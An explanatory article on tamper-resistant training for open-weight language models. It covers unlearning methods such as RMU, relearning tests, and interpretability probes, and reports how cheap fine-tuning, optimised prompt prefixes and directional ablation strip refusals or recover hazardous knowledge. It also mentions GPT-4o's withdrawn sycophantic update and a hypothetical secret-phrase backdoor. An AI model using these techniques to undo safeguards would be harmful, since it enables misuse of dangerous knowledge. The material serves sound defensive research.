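# What tamper-resistant training changes inside a language model

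## What is tamper-resistant training, and how can researchers look inside a defended model?

Tamper-resistant training is a group of methods for training a language model so that its safeguards keep working after someone else changes its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The methods matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Some are meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, and others to remove dangerous knowledge so that there is none for a later user to recover. Researchers disagree about how well these methods work, and much of the disagreement is about what happens inside the model. A model that starts failing a virology exam after this training may have lost the knowledge, or it may still contain the knowledge in a form that no longer affects its output.

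### Why open weights are hard to safeguard

A company that serves a model over the internet can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and withdraw a version that turns out badly. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an April update of GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outside testers found the update excessively sycophantic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Nobody can recall those copies, and whoever runs the model can switch off any filters. The only remaining protection is what the developer trained into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change that by training the model further.

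Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but isn't designed to withstand later changes to the model's weights, and it can be undone for little money. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on further training a 70-billion-parameter chat model. Afterward, the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks, while its scores on general tests held up. Further training can also weaken a model's safety unintentionally. Hsu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, cites studies in which training on harmless data had this effect.

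Defences have not changed this picture much so far. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of them variants that other researchers had specially defended. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its general ability. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the tampering that worked best against them. These tests measured refusal, so they don't show what happens to a model that has supposedly lost the knowledge itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on that sharing platform in July 2026 whose labels indicated that someone had removed the safeguards. The largest models are a partial exception. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management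 Framework*, note that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits this to well-resourced actors.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks on its weights. They assume the attacker has limited computing power, because someone with a large fraction of the computing power used for the original training could train an unprotected model from scratch. They also require the model to stay useful, since overwriting all its weights with noise would give perfect resistance but make the model worthless.

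So resistance is a matter of how much time and money an attack takes, and the published figures need careful reading. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their models withstand hostile training on thousands of examples, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

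### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For example, at the end of "The capital of France is", it can bring in what earlier layers computed at the word "France". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each position separately, passing its vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons. Both parts use the same weights for every input, while the numbers they compute, called activations, vary with the input.

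Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at one token position after $L$ layers is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention part and the MLP block of layer $\ell$ add. A final output layer turns $x_L$ into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's favoured continuation.

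This additive design lets a model hold information that doesn't show in its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there until another layer cancels it by writing the negative. The stream also has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can keep information in separate directions without interfering. A late layer can therefore block an answer while the earlier layers that produced it stay unchanged.

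Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. At each step a program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one and nudges the weights to shrink the gap. Nudging all of them takes more hardware than most users have, so many people use low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

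$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the user trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The change can then act along at most 8 independent directions, which has proved more than enough for removing refusals.

### Four families of defence

Unlearning starts from a finished model (the original model) and trains it on two sets of text. The training damages the model's performance or internal processing on the forget set, which covers the knowledge to be removed, and preserves its original behaviour on the retain set. The best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge is RMU, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction.

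A closely related family of methods corrupts a model's internal representations, the patterns of activation that encode what a text is about. Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains the model until its activations on harmful text look like random noise. This aims to leave no structure that later fine-tuning could build on. RMU, an unlearning method, also changes activations, so the two families overlap.

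Other developers train against simulated attacks. They repeatedly fine-tune the current model for some steps, as an attacker would, and then adjust the weights it had before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. The main example is TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues.

Filtering the training data works earlier than all of these, by removing hazardous documents before training. Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable current defences, because later users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But it does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt.

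Filtering also limits how researchers can study a model's insides. With the other three methods, they can subtract the defended model's weights from the original's. A model trained on filtered data has no original to compare with unless the developer does a second full training run on the unfiltered data.

### Instruments for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand true and false statements about geography through a model, records the residual stream at layer 12, and fits a weighted sum of its entries that separates the true statements from the false. If that sum sorts new statements correctly 90% of the time, the activations at layer 12 carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used this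 method on models treated with RMU, training a probe at every layer to name the right answer to four-choice questions. They trained each probe on half the questions and tested it on the other half. Testing on separate questions is essential because a probe with thousands of inputs can memorise the questions it trains on.

A probe can fail because the information is absent or because it takes a form that no weighted sum can separate. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe found.

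The logit lens needs no training. The researcher applies the model's own output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, to see which answer scores highest at that point. Suppose a toy model's stream has two entries, and the output layer scores "Paris" by the first and "Rome" by the second. Near the end of "The capital of France is", the stream is $(3, 1)$, so the lens scores Paris 3 and Rome 1. The last layer then adds $(-3, 1)$, which brings the stream to $(0, 2)$, and the model answers "Rome". Someone who saw only that answer would conclude that the model had never learned the capital of France.

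Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero and watching what changes. If a single neuron in the toy model's last layer added that $(-3, 1)$ to the stream, zeroing the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the stream at $(3, 1)$, and "Paris" returns. This is stronger evidence that the model still contained the answer than a return after fine-tuning would be, because an answer recovered by fine-tuning might come from the new data. Zeroing a few weights supplies almost no information about France, so the answer must have been in the weights that remained.

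Directional ablation applies the same logic to activations. It removes the component of the activations that lies along one chosen direction $\hat{r}$, a vector of length 1:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

With $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (0, 1)$, ablation gives $(3, 0)$, setting the second entry to zero and leaving the first unchanged. If a defence works by adding a large disturbance along $\hat{r}$ whenever hazardous text appears, ablating $\hat{r}$ should bring the old answers back. Ablation should have no effect if the defence has destroyed the knowledge, but a null result is weaker evidence than a recovery because the researcher may have picked the wrong direction.

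Singular value decomposition needs no input text at all. It works on the weight change, which is the defended model's weights minus the original model's, and splits it into a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, $v_i$, and writes along one direction in the output, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The effective rank is the number of pieces needed to account for most of the change, commonly measured by the squares of the singular values. Take

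$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 5 and 0.1, and the larger one accounts for $25/25.01$, or 99.96%, of the sum of their squares. The matrix therefore has an effective rank of 1, although its rank is 2. If the 0.1 were 5, both directions would count equally and the effective rank would be 2. Matrices in a real model have thousands of rows and are not usually diagonal, but singular value decomposition finds rotated axes along which they are.

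A low effective rank would suggest that a defence has added something like a few switches, while a high one would suggest a more diffuse change. But if the developer applied the defence with low-rank fine-tuning, the rank was capped in advance, so researchers can't infer anything about the defence itself from a low rank.

### Measuring what a model still holds

Most studies of knowledge removal test models on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues, which consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions measure hazardous knowledge indirectly. Experts wrote them about its precursors, neighbours and components, and removed any questions that seemed sensitive in themselves. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues think a low score makes it likely that a model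 lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, since using knowledge takes more than recognising it.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. These scores understate the loss because they include lucky guesses. Assuming the model guesses blindly whenever it can't answer a question, the share it could answer correctly without guessing fell from about 52% to about 8%.

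Recovery is the return of removed knowledge after an intervention, usually given as a share of the lost accuracy. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell 32.5 points to 31.2%, so an intervention that raised it to 50% would recover 18.8 points, or 58% of the loss.

A defence must also preserve the model's other abilities, which most studies check with MMLU, a test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and guessing again scores 25% on average. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score roughly 90%; untrained people recruited online got 34.5%. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only slightly, from 58.1% to 57.1%, but Li and colleagues found large drops in the two subjects closest to the removed material, virology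 and computer security, where much of what a student learns is harmless.

### Three possible answers

If a model's WMDP score falls to near chance while its MMLU score barely changes, the training may have removed the knowledge or only hidden it. Li and colleagues raised this doubt about their own method, RMU. Their probes did only slightly better than chance, but they had altered just three layers, and they allowed that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In November 2026, Tse and colleagues treated obfuscation as the established finding for unlearning methods generally.

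Tamper-resistant training may erase the knowledge from the weights. Restoring it would then take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

The knowledge may be hidden, meaning that the weights still store it and the model may still compute the answer, but something the defence added keeps the answer out of the output, as the last layer did in the toy model with Paris. Removing that obstacle should then restore the answer without teaching the model anything new.

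Alternatively, the defended model may still carry the information, but in a different direction, a different layer or a less simple form. A probe fitted to the original model would then fail on it, but one fitted to the defended model might succeed.

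## What would it mean for knowledge to be gone from a model?

Whether a defence has erased knowledge or hidden it depends on what counts as gone, and researchers use at least four definitions. Under the loosest, knowledge is gone if the model no longer produces it. A stricter definition requires that the activations carry no trace of the answer when someone asks the question. Another requires that the weights hold no information about the answer, so that no change requiring little compute can bring it back. The strictest requires that nobody can distinguish the defended model from one that never saw the relevant data.

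### What each definition requires

A model's output is the easiest thing to test, but nobody can try every prompt, and a model that fails a question in one wording may answer it in another. A model that has lost the answers should score at chance on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, rather than 0%, because it would have to recognise the right answer to avoid it reliably.

The definitions for activations and weights both use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If a question has two equally likely answers, anything that determines the answer carries 1 bit of information about it, and anything that leaves the odds at fifty-fifty carries 0 bits.

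Taken carelessly, this would make removal impossible. A model's activations nearly always carry the question, and anyone who knows the subject can work out the answer from that. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by imagining a different history. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 and all the training documents agreed. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should come out the same in both histories, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

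$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original model's weights, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the answer. The same comparison works for activations: would they differ if the answer did? It only suits facts that general knowledge can't supply. A model needs no record of the WHO to rule out a founding date a million years ago.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) apply mutual information to a model's activations before and after unlearning. They divide the information in the original model's activations about a target into a part that the defended model lacks (unlearned knowledge) and a part that both models share (residual knowledge). In their experiments, though, the target is whether a text belongs to the forget set, not the answer to a question. A model can recognise a text as virology without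 storing any of the facts in it, and a defence like RMU depends on that recognition because it treats hazardous text differently from other text.

Clean output is compatible with informative activations, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show with a theorem. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. So if moving the final activations along some direction raises all the logits equally, nothing that earlier layers write along that direction can affect the output. The activations still carry at least

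$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{N}{\tau^2}\right)$$

bits about the sensitive content, where $N$ is the strength of the signal along that direction and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise. With a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, that comes to 2 bits, as much as it takes to single out one of four options, while the output carries none. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because only the result for the output holds the prompt fixed.) The theorem establishes that such models can exist, and it takes experiments to find out whether unlearning produces them.

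The practice of comparing a model with one retrained without the deleted data comes from older work on deleting personal data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which yields a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set, from approximate unlearning, which reduces the deleted data's influence in a statistical sense. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls comparison with a retrained model the gold standard for classical machine unlearning but says it is computationally infeasible for modern language models. Comparing accuracy alone is not enough because, as *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out, a model can match a retrained one's accuracy and still treat the deleted examples differently.

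For someone worried about misuse, this last definition is too strict because it rules out a defended model that writes gibberish whenever virology comes up. Such a model is easy to tell from a retrained one, but it may hold no dangerous facts. The definition is also too loose, because a retrained model may still contain a fact that the remaining documents imply.

### A blocked lookup

A network with three weights is enough to pull the definitions apart. It answers two questions: whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949, and whether the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980 or 1981. Two of the weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, store the answers, as $+1$ for the earlier year and $-1$ for the later one. The earlier year is right in both cases, so both weights are $+1$. The input $x_i$ is 1 when someone asks question $i$ and 0 otherwise. A third weight, $g$, controls the lookup for both questions:

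$$a_i = g\,x_i, \qquad s = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2.$$

The network picks the earlier year if $s$ is positive, picks the later year if $s$ is negative, and guesses if $s$ is zero. In the original network, $g = 1$, so the WHO question gives $a_1 = 1$ and $s = 1$, and the network answers 1948.

Suppose a defence sets $g$ to 0 and changes nothing else. The WHO question gives $a_1 = 0$ and $s = 0$, so the network guesses. If the WHO had been founded in 1949, $w_1$ would be $-1$, but $a_1$ and $s$ would still be 0. The output and activations therefore carry 0 bits about the answer, so the network passes the tests on both. It fails the test on weights because $w_1$ still carries the full bit. Setting $g$ back to 1 restores both facts, although that change contains no information about either.

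The earlier toy model, whose last layer turned "Paris" into "Rome", passes only the output test, because its activations favoured "Paris" until that layer. Setting $w_1$ and $w_2$ to zero would remove the facts, but an inspector could still tell the network from a retrained one, whose unused weights would probably be near their random starting values instead of exactly zero.

| Change to the network | Output | Activations | Weights | Same as retrained |
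|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later layer cancels the answer | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| The lookup is blocked ($g = 0$) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| The stored answers are zero | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Retraining without the facts | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Something like the blocked lookup happens in RMU models. Deeb and Roger note that cleverly worded prompts can draw out knowledge that linear probes miss in these models.

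### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Nobody knows where to look for a fact in a model with 8 billion weights, so Deeb and Roger test whether the fact is still there by trying to recover it. Fine-tuning on the removed facts could teach them again, so Deeb and Roger choose facts that can't be inferred from one another and randomly divide them into two groups, T and V. The defence has to remove both groups. The tester then fine-tunes the defended model on T alone and measures its accuracy on V. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't reveal when Pac-Man was released, so correct answers on V must come from knowledge already in the weights.

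The three-weight network shows why such training can reveal a fact that it never mentions. Suppose a tester trains the blocked network on the WHO fact alone, using the standard loss $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-s})$, which falls as $s$ rises. At $g = 0$ the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial g} = -\tfrac{1}{2}w_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = -\tfrac{1}{2}g = 0.$$

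Training moves each weight against its slope, so the first step raises $g$ and leaves $w_1$ unchanged. As soon as $g$ is above zero, the Pac-Man question gives a positive $s$ and the network answers 1980. If the defence had set both stored answers to zero and left $g$ at 1, the slopes would swap, so training would rebuild $w_1$ while $w_2$ stayed at zero, and the network would still guess about Pac-Man.

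*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes much the same explanation for large models, in which unlearning adds a single mechanism that inhibits many facts, and fine-tuning on a few of those facts removes the mechanism for all of them.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and built four sets of facts. One consists of 20th-century events and their years. Another draws on MMLU, with the subjects sorted into ten categories that have little in common. A third, WMDP-Deduped, keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP after aggressive filtering for overlap. The last pairs invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. T had 628 questions and V had 157. The defences used plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so hiding a fact in only one format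 was not enough to pass the test.

They tried three defences: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set) and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They tuned each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. On all three sets of facts from the model's original training, retraining on T restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

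That 88% slightly overstates recovery because it is a ratio of accuracies that include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, but a model that had lost everything and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 38%. If we count only the points above chance, the recovery rate is about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's retain accuracy fell to 25%, and retraining on T still recovered a large share of the removed dates.

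For the invented birthdays, RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers the recovery rate was below 35%, about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger had first reported successful recovery here too. Then a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and they found that some names appeared with several birth years. Fixing the data reversed the result. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which makes them easier for a defence to remove. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts make unlearning look more effective than it is.

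*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also tested unlearning on invented birthdays. Gradient ascent, which only raises the error on the forget set, lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 99.3% to 23.5%, but retraining on T brought it back to 87.2%. So it isn't settled whether facts learned in fine-tuning are easy to erase.

Deeb and Roger ran two further experiments to check the test itself. In the first, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until its accuracy reached 98%. They then applied gradient difference to only the second half, leaving the layers that had learned the facts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birthdays but stayed at 82% on others of the same kind. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%, so the test detected the knowledge that was still there. In the second experiment, they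 retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, so the test detected almost no knowledge in a model that had none.

Later groups have used the same design on newer defences. Guo and colleagues take blocks of layers from an unlearned model, put them back into the original model and repeat the unlearning there, so that changes elsewhere can't hide what the blocks still contain. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that retraining easily reverses changes along the directions in which activations vary most, so they steer unlearning away from those directions.

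| Defence | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (Guo and colleagues, WMDP-Deduped) | 65.6% | 29.9% | 64.9% | 98% |
| Block re-insertion (Guo and colleagues, WMDP-Deduped) | 65.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% | 26% |
| RMU (Xiao and colleagues, biology only) | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Best combination (Xiao and colleagues, biology only) | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

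RMU fails clearly in both studies. The best combination Xiao and colleagues tried keeps the model near chance after retraining and lowers its MMLU score by less than a point.

### Tests that teach

Feng and colleagues object that many published recoveries don't show what knowledge a defended model retained, because the test itself may have taught the model the answers. Their clearest evidence comes from TOFU, a widely used benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from it and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that predates the benchmark, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy then rose significantly on the remaining questions, whose answers it could not have learned. The questions must share some pattern that gives answers away, which might be as simple as correct options tending to be longer. A defended model would pick up the same pattern, and a tester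 would mistake the higher accuracy for recovered knowledge.

Prompts can carry information as well. In one earlier attack on an RMU model, a computer-optimised prefix of 100 tokens raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the prefix can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Recording the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix was large enough to hold every answer the model got right. But the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to the other 1,290 or so would have got into it.

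Feng and colleagues ran an experiment in which a prefix could have carried memorised answers from one model to another. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a prefix on that copy. Putting the prefix in front of the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried the answers, or it may just have helped a small model cope with multiple-choice questions. Testing a prefix optimised on a copy that hadn't memorised the answers would distinguish between these explanations.

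Their other complaint is that results depend on how the tester scores an answer. With an optimised prefix, a defended model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. When they fine-tuned a defended model, letter scores returned to about the original level, but scores based on the full text of each option did not, especially after negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that trains a model to treat the forget set as answers to avoid. They also searched for short prompts that would make a model write the right answer, and found that answers were easier to extract after NPO than from the original model.

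They draw two principles from this: a test should put as little information as possible into the model, and it should cover the ways people will use the model, including free writing. Deeb and Roger's design meets the first principle best on the invented birthdays, where the untaught model's score of 31.2% limits how much the questions could give away. They could not run that control on the other three sets because the model already knew those facts, so shared patterns may account for some of the 88%. But those patterns would have to be very strong to lift an RMU model from 29.9% to 64.9%, as happened in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The objection still holds on the second principle, since Deeb and Roger tested only multiple-choice answers after retraining.

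There are other ways to test a model without teaching it the answers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) adds a test that retrains the defended model on general instruction-following examples unrelated to the forget set. Pruning and directional ablation carry even less risk of teaching the answers, because they only remove things from the model.

The most informative control is a model that never had the data and is given the same retraining as the model that had it deleted. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses such a control for knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and *UNO* (2025) uses one for image generators. In *UNO*, one type of model trained on celebrity faces regained a deleted attribute more readily than its control learned it, so the deletion had left some trace. Models trained on handwritten digits regained the deleted digit less readily than their controls learned it.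 Either result would be hard to interpret without the controls, because some recovery is ordinary learning, which can be quick even in a model that holds nothing about the fact. Such a control is usually too expensive for large language models, although a developer who filters training data may have one.

### When nothing comes back

If retraining on T brings back V, and the questions don't reveal the answers, the weights must have held V. If retraining doesn't bring V back, there are several possible explanations, including that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning test to 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, while some others regained little because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour.

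A working model can also hide each fact separately. Suppose the three-weight network has a separate control for each question, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and both are set to zero. Training on the WHO fact then raises $g_1$ but leaves $g_2$ unchanged, so the network keeps guessing about Pac-Man although $w_2$ still holds the answer. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a defence hid each fact in a different part of the model, their test might not detect the hidden facts.

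This possibility complicates the good result of Xiao and colleagues. Their explanation is that when someone retrains the model on many examples, the updates along the less prominent directions point different ways and cancel out. If that is right, it explains why training on T fails to restore V, but V could still be in the model, because locks specific to each fact would produce the same score as erasure.

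Suppose a developer trains a model to withhold hazardous facts unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and this behaviour survives fine-tuning. Outsiders who downloaded the weights and retrained on T would recover nothing from V, so the test would indicate that the facts were gone. But the facts would still be in the weights, because the developer could get every answer by typing the phrase. If the developer used the same training without a secret phrase, there would be little reason to think that the facts had disappeared.

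No current defence is known to resist fine-tuning that well. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a RepNoise model by retraining it, once they had searched widely enough for settings that worked. But tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model resist fine-tuning, and their test uses fine-tuning to reveal what a model knows. The better a defence works, the less a failed recovery shows about whether the knowledge is gone.

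## What does RMU do to a model's activations?

RMU's effects on a model's internals are easier to study than those of most defences, because its training objective specifies what the activations should become. Li and colleagues designed it to disrupt the residual stream at one early layer whenever the text is hazardous, so that later layers can't use it. RMU largely works this way, which explains why one simple intervention can restore much of the hazardous knowledge without retraining.

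### The training objective

RMU uses two copies of the original model. One stays frozen while training changes the other. Before training starts, the program draws a random vector $u$, with every entry between 0 and 1, and scales it to length 1. The same $u$ then serves for the whole run. For each token $t$ in the forget set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

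averaged over tokens. Here $h(t)$ is the trained copy's residual stream after a chosen layer, and $c$ sets the length of the target. Every hazardous token has the same target whatever the text is about, so a perfect score would mean that the stream at that layer no longer depended on the text at all.

For tokens in the retain set, the target is the frozen copy's own activation $h_0(t)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2.$$

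Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7 of 32, a target of length 6.5 and $\alpha = 1200$, so the objective gives far more weight to preserving activations on ordinary text than to disturbing them on hazardous text. For the larger Yi-34B, they chose layer 15 and a target of length 300.

RMU updates only the MLP blocks in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. Each block has one set of weights that determines when each neuron fires and another that determines what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. The released code trains only the second set. In Zephyr-7B, that is three matrices, one per layer, or about 2.4% of the model's weights.

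This restriction suggests how the model comes to treat hazardous text differently. RMU can't create new virology detectors because it can't change when neurons fire, but it can use existing neurons that fire on virology and seldom on anything else. Training can shift those neurons' outputs towards $u$ with little increase in the retain loss, because they rarely fire on the retain set. The neurons then push activations towards $u$ mainly when the text is about virology.

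The retain set was Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected papers on general biology and code on general computing, but they got better results when the retain set was unlike the forget set, apparently because similar text retaught the model the removed material. The objective therefore doesn't directly protect harmless biology. Still, when they trained Yi-34B, the length of its activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 steps but stayed near its original value on the general biology and computing texts.

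### Swamping a signal without deleting it

The model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before passing it to each attention or MLP block, a step left out of the sum of layer outputs given earlier. Each block therefore responds to the relative sizes of the vector's components and not to its overall length, and RMU exploits this.

Suppose the stream at some token holds a useful signal of length 10, and the defence adds a random vector of length 100 at right angles to it. With the signal along the first axis and the random vector along the second, the stream goes from $(10, 0)$ to $(10, 100)$. Its length is now

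$$\sqrt{10^2 + 100^2} \approx 100.5.$$

If the standard length is 1, the next block used to receive $(1, 0)$ and now receives about $(0.1, 0.995)$. The signal is a tenth of its former size, and nearly all of the block's input is noise. But the signal is still 10 before rescaling, so directional ablation of the second axis turns $(10, 100)$ back into $(10, 0)$, and the block again receives $(1, 0)$ after rescaling.

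Real signals won't lie at exact right angles to $u$, so ablation also removes the part of them that lies along $u$. This loss is small because, in Zephyr-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream, a vector in an unrelated direction has on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length along any given axis.

The forget loss's target is $(0, 100)$, where the signal is gone, but training might stop short of it. At the start, the squared distance from $(10, 0)$ to the target is 10,100. Adding the random vector reduces it to 100, which removes 99% of the loss and leaves the signal unchanged. To remove the last 1%, the MLP blocks would have to cancel a signal that differs for every token, and subtracting thousands of particular vectors is much harder to learn than adding one constant vector.

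### Taking the added vector away

In 2024, two researchers on an AI safety mentoring programme tested this on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li's group had released. They ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original and defended models and compared the activations at the last token. The two models' activations pointed in nearly the same direction until the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its loss. At that point their directions diverged abruptly, and the defended model's activations became much larger in magnitude.

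They then estimated the added direction by averaging the difference between the two models' activations over hazardous prompts. RMU had used one random vector for biology and another for cybersecurity, so there were two directions, and they ablated both at once. The defended model had answered hazardous questions with gibberish. After the ablation, it wrote sensible sentences, and its activations returned most of the way to those of the original model. On WMDP, the ablation recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Applied to the scores Li and colleagues published, those recoveries would raise accuracy in biology from 31.2% to about 54% (the original model scored 63.7%) and in cybersecurity from 28.2% to about 35% (the original scored 44.0%).

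The biology result is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still in the weights, as it was in the three-weight network with the blocked lookup. An average over a few prompts is unlikely to contain the answers to more than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

But the recovery was incomplete, and the ablated model gave fluent but wrong answers to some questions that the original model had answered correctly. The researchers therefore attributed RMU's effect to two mechanisms, a shallow one that adds a lot of noise to the residual stream and can be undone by ablation, and a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the noise is removed.

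The researchers offered a guess about the deeper part, based on which weights RMU trains. Suppose a neuron used to add $(3, 0)$ to the stream on virology questions, and later layers relied on that contribution. If training changes its output to $(1, 50)$, ablating the second axis leaves $(1, 0)$, only a third of the original contribution. On this account, RMU repurposes neurons that carried useful information and overwrites the weights that produced their old output. The researchers' preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

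At least some of the gap could have more mundane explanations. The estimated directions may be slightly off, leaving some noise after the ablation. The disturbance may also vary from prompt to prompt in ways that a single average misses. Cybersecurity recovered less than biology, but that doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

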